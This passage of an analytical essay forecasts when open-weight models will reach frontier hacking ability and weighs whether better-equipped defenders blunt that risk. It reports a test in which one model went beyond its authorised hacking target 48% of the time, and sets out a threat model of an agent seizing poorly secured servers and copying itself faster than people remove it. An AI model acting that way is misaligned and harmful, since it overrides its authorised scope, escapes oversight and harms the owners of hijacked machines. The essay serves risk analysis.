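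But several of those gains may not repeat. Faster releases can remove a delay only once. Open-weight developers may also have done best on the coding and agent tasks that everyone was already training for, and those results are weaker evidence of how quickly they will reproduce a new capability.

Lambert expects closed companies to draw clearly ahead, despite being surprised that they had not done so by mid-2026. One reason is that companies now improve models by letting them practise real tasks, and people who use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex all day supply such tasks and reveal where the agents fail. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without sending anything back, so its developer learns much less.

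For abilities that first appeared in late 2026, a lag of six to ten months seems more likely than two to four, because restrictions on both chips and distillation are tightening and the jump to Astra's level was large. GLM-5.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are good reasons not to raise the estimate much further. With that lag, the first open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would appear between March and July 2027. A release in January would be surprising but not implausible. A release after 2027 would probably mean that developers had begun to withhold weights or that the chip rule had worked unusually well.

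### Defenders with better models

The main objection to this approach is that the date when a small operator gets a capability may not matter much, because governments and large companies will have something better by then. If attackers and defenders both improve, a hacking model that would have been devastating in 2026 might be a nuisance in 2027.

Defenders have advantages. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI introduced a model that finds vulnerabilities and develops fixes for them, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes plans to expand access for trusted defenders. A large company can run such a model on all its software before an attacker has an equivalent. In tests by Irregular, even GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one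 attack can stop millions more.

In the same article, Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that defenders move too slowly for this to work. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. It might have access to a better model than the gang and still be running software that nobody has updated for months.

A second reply is that some harms depend on an absolute level of ability. Under its safety rules, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. That ability does not disappear when a better model comes out. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly does not yet cover open-weight ones, so the first downloadable model to pass that threshold might not get a government review.

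Self-replication is a clearer case. An agent looking for a place to run can search for the weakest suitable server anywhere, so it does not have to break into the best-defended company. If defenders secured 99% of a million suitable servers, 10,000 would remain vulnerable. Once a model can take over unsecured servers and set up copies faster than people remove them, better models elsewhere do not automatically stop it.

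The distinction is imperfect because the threshold depends on what defenders do. If owners fix their servers sooner, the agent needs more skill to find a place to run. If cloud companies detect stolen payment details faster, each copy has less time to produce another. Defenders can therefore raise the threshold, but they have to do it on the machines an agent would use, including those owned by people with no security staff.

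The objection is weakest for careless operators. In a test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An open-weight developer could match Astra's hacking ability without matching its restraint, and an operator could train the restraint away while trying to remove refusals. Someone who only wanted such a model to finish a job might not learn that it was using a stranger's server until the stranger complained.
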